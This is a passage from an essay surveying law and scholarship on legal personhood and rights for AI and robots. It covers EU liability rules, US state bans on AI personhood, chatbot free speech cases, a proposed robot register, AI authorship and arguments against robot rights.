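Some of this disagreement is about words. Bryson and her co-authors treat anything with legal rights or duties of its own as a legal person to that extent, so a robot with only a duty to pay would qualify. Pagallo reserves the term for a fuller legal status. His distinction is useful because a legislature can consider a robot's role in business without first deciding whether it has dignity. But it does not solve the problem of inadequate compensation. Roman law generally limited what a master owed on a slave's dealings to the value of the *peculium*. If the warehouse robot's 100,000 euros were a *peculium* of that kind, the neighbour would still be 400,000 euros short.

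Legislatures sometimes limit liability, as in company law, because people invest more readily when they can lose only what they put in. A bank that lends to a small company can check its accounts or ask a director for a personal guarantee. A pedestrian hit by the company's van can do neither, so the law requires the company to insure the van. Companies also have directors whom a court can disqualify or imprison, and shareholders who lose money when the company pays damages. A robot with its own fund but no directors or shareholders would have limited liability without these safeguards. In *Robot as Legal Person*, Avila Negri also criticises modelling electronic personhood on the corporation.

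But the same danger already exists in company law. The owner of the warehouse robot could put it in a company with 100,000 euros and no other assets. The company would owe the neighbour the full amount but pay only a fifth of it, unless it had insurance or a court held the owner liable for its debt. The neighbour's best hope might then be a claim against the manufacturer. Paragraph 59(f) does not specify whether a robot's liability would replace that of its owner and maker or be added to it. If it were added, the neighbour could sue the robot as well and would lose no existing claim. The liability shield that Bryson and her co-authors feared depends on replacement, which a legislature could expressly forbid.

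### European law since the resolution

The Commission did not propose electronic personhood in its April 2018 communication on AI. Parliament abandoned the idea in a resolution on civil liability adopted on 20 October 2020, in which it considered it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. It proposed instead that operators of high-risk systems be strictly liable and carry insurance, with a cap of 2 million euros for death or injury and 1 million for property damage. If the law had classed the warehouse robot as high-risk, the neighbour would have recovered everything.

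That proposal did not become law either. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the people and companies that develop, supply or use AI systems, and none on the systems themselves. It is mainly designed to prevent harm and has no general scheme for compensating victims. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims of AI systems to prove fault. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in May that the EU institutions had agreed to simplify parts of the AI Act before most of it was due to apply in August.

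The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, comes closer to addressing the problem that Parliament raised in 2017. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer can remain liable for defects caused by updates under its control. Where technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively hard to prove, a court can presume them if the victim shows that they are likely. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

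The directive still leaves gaps. The victim has to show that the product was defective, sometimes with the help of a presumption, and manufacturers generally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the neighbouring business would probably have to rely on national liability rules for its wall, whereas a family whose house the robot had hit could use the directive. But where the directive applies, it makes a manufacturer or another business in the supply chain pay, without requiring the robot to have a legal status.

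### American bans

Several American states have gone further than the EU and prohibited AI personhood by statute. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022. It denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but does not change the status of existing companies (*Idaho Legislation*). According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), the public debate at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights, and AI was almost an afterthought. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023.

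The Utah Legislature followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, atmospheric gases, the weather or plants. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged the law in court as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

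Newer bills are more often about AI itself. Tennessee's became law in April 2026. Its sponsors had cited AI systems appointed as chief executives, chatbots standing for election and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). LegiList's *SB 837* reports that the original bill also defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate reduced it to a single clarification that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or machines.

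Other states have considered broader bills. One in Ohio would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness. Wisconsin's would have barred AI systems from marrying or from holding any other legal rights or responsibilities. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and its sponsor, Representative Maynard, wanted to stop anyone from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). The bill appears to have stalled. LegiList's *HB 3546* lists no action after 21 April, and in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quoted Maynard as hoping to bring back some of his ideas on AI. In September, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky's legislature, announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from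 using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

The sponsors in Oklahoma and Kentucky share the worry that Bryson and her co-authors raised in 2017, but a ban does little about it for now. AI systems have no legal personality under existing American law, so companies cannot yet transfer their liability to them. As AI Frontiers points out, a ban mainly stops judges from recognising AI persons on their own initiative. The Idaho and Utah provisions contain no rule on who must pay when an AI system causes damage, and a company with few assets could still own the system.

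### Should legislatures keep the option open?

Most critics of the bans do not want to make today's AI systems legal persons. AI Frontiers accepts that personhood is probably unwarranted for current language models, but is concerned with future agents that pursue their own goals. If such an agent caused harm without identifiable human fault, a legal status might let a court reach the agent's assets. An agent that needed money or computing power might also obey the law to avoid losing them, even if it felt no fear. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue for such reasons that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts. It admits that nobody yet knows whether legal penalties would influence an AI system's behavior like this.

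AI Frontiers also takes the risks of granting personhood seriously. An AI system that could own property might accumulate wealth and power at human expense, and a company could make millions of copies of a system that had the right to vote. AI Frontiers would address these risks with narrower laws, such as a ban on AI voting. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the bills, adds that existing law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm. This is a fair answer to the claim that a ban is urgent, but it also weakens the case for personhood, since a legislature could use the same rules to hold humans liable for what autonomous agents do.

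A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review overstates its case when it objects that the laws close the question permanently. But repeal requires someone to put the subject back on the agenda, and the article suggests ways to make that automatic. A ban could expire after ten years unless lawmakers renewed it, or a finding by a scientific body such as the National Academies could trigger a review. Under either approach, a state could still deny AI personhood in the meantime.

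Other recent authors oppose legal personhood for AI. Bryson has become more categorical since 2017, when her argument rested on the difficulty of holding robots to account. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, maintains that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that making any artefact a legal person would therefore damage justice and democracy. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, their "swarm-like nature" would make them poor candidates for human-like rights. They also oppose giving AI a legal status like a company's, partly because of the risk of losing control of AI.

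*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, takes the opposite approach. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations (both rights and responsibilities) that societies confer to solve practical problems. A legislature can confer some of these without the others. It might give an AI agent that makes contracts an identity, so that others can identify and sanction it, without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. Leibo and colleagues also warn that designers can exploit people by making a system seem like a person. The vacuum cleaner that begs its owner for an upgrade is a similar case.

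Their approach avoids the open letter's objection that a robot person would have to receive human rights. It does not by itself answer Bryson's original objection, because a sanction is little use to a victim if the agent cannot pay. To compensate the neighbour with the broken wall in full, the bundle would have to include insurance or a guarantor for the missing 400,000 euros. Utah's law would forbid even that limited form of personhood, although the neighbour would be fully paid.

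## Speech, authorship, registration and the case against robot rights

While legislatures debated whether a machine could be a legal person, several We Robot papers addressed narrower questions, such as whether the US Constitution might protect a machine's speech or whether a machine could be the author of a picture. Another paper argued in 2021 that the subject of robot rights distracts from the harm that machines do to people.

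### Free speech without a human speaker

At We Robot 2016, the law professors Norton and Massaro asked in *Siriously?* whether the US First Amendment's protection of speech could cover a future AI's output when no human was accountable for it. They found "surprisingly few barriers" in existing theory and doctrine. Margot Kaminski, the discussant, then wrote a sequel with them, which Ann Bartow reviewed for Jotwell in 2017.

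As Bartow explains, the three authors give two main reasons why the speaker need not be human. Speech is valuable to the people who hear or read it, and they can learn from a text no matter what produced it. Courts also distrust the government as a censor, whoever is speaking. Companies already benefit from both ideas. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court affirmed that freedom of speech applies to corporations. A speaker doesn't need feelings either, since the law protects cruel speech regardless of the emotional damage it does.

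These reasons support a right for human listeners better than a right for the machine. If the government bans a chatbot's political commentary, the readers who wanted it lose something and can complain on their own behalf. A court would need a further reason to give the chatbot itself a right. The authors suggest that a sufficiently advanced AI might one day show enough signs of personhood, but that depends on what the machine is like, a question the argument about listeners avoids.

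Bartow raises the most basic objection on behalf of the late C. Edwin Baker, a scholar who held that the First Amendment exists to promote human liberty. In his view, a doctrine that doesn't require human speakers is already mistaken, and extending it to machines would make the mistake worse. In the published article, *Siri-ously?*, Massaro and Norton (2016) leave room for this objection. They call the protection of AI speech possible but not inevitable, and say that thinking about it may lead people to reconsider the doctrine. They also argue that the government could regulate a machine's speech to serve its listeners, as well as protect it.

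Defamation is a more practical difficulty, because liability often depends on what the speaker knew or intended. The sequel suggests that judges could treat an AI speaker as a dependent legal person, and that someone could unplug it if it lost the case. Unplugging it would not compensate the person it had defamed. Two posters at the 2016 conference also had legal personhood in their titles (We Robot, 2016). Migle Laukyte's title referred to "parallels, lessons, and suggestions" on personhood for robots, and Joanna Bac's linked "dependent legal personhood" for software to patent law.

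A federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had been using its Character.AI chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbots' output was expressive content like music or games, according to *When Chatbots Talk*. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) records. The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. Because that right belongs to the users, the company could invoke it without anyone treating the chatbot as a rights holder.

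*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. Conway left open whether chatbot output can be speech, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* more accurately calls her decision a "punt". Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* reports that a state court in Georgia has suggested such output could be expressive speech. The parties in *Garcia* and in similar suits in several states reportedly settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review Conway's order.

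### A family register for machines

Colin Jones, a law professor at Doshisha University in Kyoto, began with the problem of defining a robot. The book *Robot Law* has almost as many definitions as chapters, and he thought a regulator couldn't use any of them to decide whether a particular machine was a robot. In *The Robot Koseki*, Jones (2019) proposed using a register instead. A machine that met the requirements and was on the register would be a "Robot" with a capital R. Any other machine, whatever it could do, would be a mere drone, vacuum cleaner or toy.

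Jones's model is the koseki, Japan's family register. An entry normally covers a married couple and any children who share their surname. Local authorities run the system under the Ministry of Justice. In common-law countries, officials certify births, marriages and divorces separately, but the koseki records family relationships together. It also confirms Japanese nationality. Jones describes it as "family law for everyone else", because it lets outsiders check relationships that affect them, for example to find out who may sign a contract for a child.

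Jones thinks family law suits robots because a robot acts as a single unit, though its behaviour usually results from the combined work of a manufacturer, programmer, owner and user. Like robots, children move about unpredictably and sometimes hurt people, and courts have long had rules on when their parents are liable. The law could treat robots as "perpetual children", provided courts could identify their "parents".

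On this model, a robot's entry would have to identify the people behind it, and someone would have to update the entry when the robot changed hands. Jones leaves the technical, legal and other requirements to "registration protocols", which would also govern how other systems interact with the register. He wants the register to do more than a car register, since an unregistered car can still enter a car park. An automatic door, for instance, might stay closed to a robot without a valid register entry.

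The law could then favour registered robots. The police might need a warrant to get at the recordings stored in a registered home companion. If a registered robot caused damage, the victim might have to prove that someone had been negligent, while strict liability would apply to unregistered ones. Jones offers these rules only as illustrations, but the liability rule has a serious drawback, because it would encourage owners to register their robots by making it harder for victims to recover damages. The business next to the damaged warehouse could learn from the register who had made, programmed and owned the robot, but it would still have to prove that one of them had been careless. Jones also suggests rewarding registration with lower taxes, which would avoid this problem.

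He expects some people to object that strict liability for unregistered machines would discourage innovation. He replies, adapting what parents tell children who wave pointed sticks, that it is only innovation until someone loses an eye, and that the person who loses it is unlikely to be the innovator.

Registration does not make a robot a legal person. A registered car has no rights, though a company becomes a legal person through registration because company law gives registration that effect. The koseki records a person's status but does not create legal personhood. A Japanese baby is a legal person from birth, before anyone files the paperwork, and foreigners living in Japan are legal persons without a koseki of their own. Jones asks why supporters of robot personhood have not proposed letting robots sue their owners or report human wrongdoing to the authorities, and why an "abused" robot,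 or someone acting for it, should not be able to go to court. A legislature would have to grant any such right separately.

### Authorship as a category mistake

At the same 2019 conference, Kate Darling chaired a panel on AI and authorship, according to the *We Robot Preliminary Program, Update 1* (Froomkin, 2019). The panel included *Death of the AI Author* (2019), by copyright scholar Carys Craig and We Robot co-founder Ian Kerr. Craig and Kerr argue that calling an AI an author is a category mistake, so the description would be wrong however much the machine improved.

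Craig and Kerr were responding to scholars who thought that, as software became more sophisticated and independent, copyright law might accept it as an author with little change. Those scholars focused on what an author must do, such as produce something original, whereas Craig and Kerr ask what an author must be. They build on an older criticism of the "romantic author", the solitary genius who creates from nothing. According to that criticism, real authors borrow from earlier works and write for other people. Craig and Kerr use it to argue against machine authorship, even though rejecting the idea of the genius might seem to support it. If authorship is a form of communication through which people develop themselves and their relationships, producing original text is not enough to make a machine an author.

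American copyright law already recognises some authors that do not fit this account. When employees create something as part of their job, the law treats the employer, often a company, as the author. Craig and Kerr can still hold their position, because human employees did the writing and the position concerns what authorship is, not only how a statute uses the word.

Their claim that a machine's capabilities are irrelevant faces a harder objection, because taking part in a relationship itself seems to require certain capabilities. If a future machine had a self to develop and cared about its readers, Craig and Kerr would need to explain why it was still not communicating in the required sense. Their argument is much stronger against the idea that a machine becomes an author simply because its pictures or stories are good.

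In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* (2026). The Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. In 2025, a federal appeals court agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author, though the Act does not define "author", as Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains.

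On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined, without giving reasons, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The refusal left the decision against him in place but was not a ruling on the merits, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in another case.

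The result fits Craig and Kerr's conclusion but does not confirm their theory. The appeals court interpreted a statute, which Congress could amend, and an amendment would not change what Craig and Kerr think an author is. Thaler's application also shows that the law can treat a machine as an author without making it a legal person. He wanted the law to recognise the machine as the author, but he claimed the copyright for himself.

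### The case against robot rights

*Debunking Robot Rights* (2021), by the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the design researcher Jelle van Dijk and the lawyer Frank Pasquale, attacked the idea of robot rights on three grounds. They presented it at We Robot 2021, with the AI researcher Deb Raji as discussant. The journal First Monday published the final version as *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (2024).

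Their metaphysical argument is that machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights. It goes back to Birhane and van Dijk's *Robot Rights?* (2020), which was partly a response to people who compared robots with slaves. A slave is a being whom others have wronged by denying them freedom. For Birhane and van Dijk, to be human is to have a lived, bodily experience within a social world. Tools are part of that experience but have none of their own. Birhane and van Dijk think that animals, unlike robots, can also have rights.

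This argument is too strong as a claim about law, since rivers and companies already have legal rights without having any experience. It is more plausible as a claim about moral status. If experience requires a living body, which is disputed, a machine could pass Hubbard's behavioural test for personhood without having any experience. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Butlin and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility, though not a certainty, that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. It asks AI companies to assess their systems and prepare policies, but does not ask legislatures to grant rights.

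David Gunkel, a philosopher and the best-known defender of robot rights, rejects the assumption he finds on both sides that everything must be either a person or property. In The MIT Press Reader's *2020*, an essay that predates the conference paper, he calls this division arguably arbitrary and specific to certain cultures. He also argues that robot rights need not be human rights, and that a robot could have a single right, such as privacy. This answers the claim that rights for robots make no sense, but it does not give a reason to grant any.

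Birhane and colleagues' ethical argument is that AI ethics should concentrate on limiting machines that harm people, especially the most marginalised. They point to the poorly paid workers on whom supposedly autonomous systems depend, the environmental damage from building those systems, and their use in surveillance. They argue that talk of robot rights acts as a "smoke screen" for the companies responsible.

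The harms could be as serious as they say even if the debate about robot rights does not make them worse. To show that it does, they would need evidence that attention to machines reduces attention to people. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) is more moderate. It warns that some arguments about robot rights may unintentionally draw attention away from human vulnerability, but it does not conclude that people should stop asking about the moral status of machines. Someone could give priority to human vulnerability and still want a few philosophers to work on the question.

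Birhane and colleagues argue on legal grounds that robot rights would resemble corporate rights more than human rights, and that corporate rights have weakened workers, consumers and voters by giving capital more influence over law and politics. Norton and Massaro used the precedent of corporate rights to show how easily free speech doctrine could extend to AI, which Birhane and colleagues see as the danger. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* recounts that in 2014, four years after *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court held that privately held companies can also have a right to the free exercise of religion. Lawmakers who allow companies to own property and make contracts may not expect courts to give those companies constitutional rights as well.

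Birhane and colleagues also draw a comparison with gun ownership. Many American gun owners are deeply attached to their weapons, and the authors accuse the Supreme Court of putting gun owners' rights above public safety. They fear that judges could likewise protect harmful technology from regulation, since a right can cut short the democratic debate over whose interests should come first. If a state required companion chatbots to remind users every hour that they were talking to a machine, for example, a company might already challenge the rule as a restriction on its own speech. If the chatbot had a right to free speech too, the company's lawyers could bring a second claim in the chatbot's name.

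*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that a state may dissolve a company it has created but may not revoke a human being's fundamental rights, which makes corporate-style rights for AI less alarming. An AI with a company's legal status would therefore come with an "off-switch". This would help lawmakers who want to get rid of the AI altogether, but it would be less useful for regulating it, because a state that could dissolve a company may still be unable to limit what the company spends on elections.

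Defenders of robot rights can reply that a legislature can grant robots rights narrower than free speech. Virginia gave delivery robots the rights and responsibilities of pedestrians, and the political scientist Josh Gellers has cited the law as proof that robots with legal rights already exist. *The Virginia Incident*, a critical blog post, quotes Gunkel's more careful statement that the legislature was not trying to settle "the big questions" of moral standing or personhood. The word "right" may still suggest too much, because a traffic law can require drivers to stop for a robot without giving the robot a claim of its own, just as a cruelty statute can protect animals without giving them one.

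### Do these arguments reach Darling's proposal?

The metaphysical argument does not apply to Darling's proposed cruelty law, which would neither give robots rights nor assume that they have experiences. Birhane and colleagues also say that the right question is how granting or denying rights would affect people, and Darling's proposal already depends on the answer.

The ethical argument applies in part, because police and courts have limited time. A prosecutor who charges someone with kicking a robot dog is not spending that time on a company whose software harms its users. A law that took few resources to enforce might be worth having if it reduced violence, but nobody has yet shown that this one would.

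A company could not sue in the name of a robot that had no rights, so the comparison with corporate rights applies less directly, but the company could still benefit from the law. Birhane and colleagues object to laws that make people defer to machines, and this law could have that effect if a company gave a security robot big eyes and a friendly voice so that it counted as a social robot. A person who knocked it over to stop it filming them might then face a cruelty charge as well as a claim for damage. Lawmakers could exclude robots used for surveillance or policing, but they might not think to do so, and the manufacturers would probably lobby against the exclusion.

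People do not always distinguish between protecting robots for their own sake and protecting them to discourage human cruelty. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, one participant who had watched a video of someone abusing an animal-like robot thought the robot should be able to defend itself. A law meant only to discourage cruelty could attract supporters who believe robots should have rights.

### The 2025 and 2026 programmes

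No paper at the 2025 conference in Windsor, Canada, had "personhood" in its title, according to Windsor Law's *We Robot 2025* (2025). Clare Huntington's "AI Companions and Family Law" shared the prize for best paper with "Consensus ad artificialis" by Katie Szilagyi and Marina Pavlovic. The word was also absent from the titles in the preliminary programme for the April 2026 conference in Berlin, according to We Robot's *Conference Program* (2026). That programme listed papers on negligence in agentic AI, on "AI risk bonds" as a way to govern liability, and on how public, corporate and private ownership of robots compare.

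None of this shows that We Robot has lost interest in personhood. A paper on ownership or liability may discuss it at length, and Norton and Massaro wrote about nonhuman speakers in 2016 without putting "personhood" in their title. A title can also wrongly suggest that a paper is about personhood. "Intention, But Hybrid: A New Test for Posthuman Agents" by Janko Munjić, which was on the Berlin programme, might sound like a proposal to hold machines criminally responsible.

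Munjić (2026) takes a different approach in *Hybrid Intention in Criminal Law*, a related paper for another conference. It proposes a test for attributing criminal responsibility when a person acts through an AI system. A court would ask whether a human set out to achieve something, whether the system contributed more than an instrument would, and whether the human could realistically have stepped in. In his example, a manoeuvre based on live images injures a blood vessel during AI-assisted keyhole surgery, and the court would consider whether anyone could have foreseen the injury and had time to stop it. The test keeps criminal guilt with human beings and, Munjić says, avoids "the personification of machines". If the Berlin paper uses the same test, it does not propose any legal status for AI.

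*The Phantom Agent* (2026), an article from Stanford, goes further by letting the law treat an AI system's own conduct as intentional for particular purposes, such as a wrongful death claim against a chatbot company. It still rejects personhood, arguing that attributing agency in this way achieves the same practical results. That is plausible as long as the defendant is a company that can pay damages.
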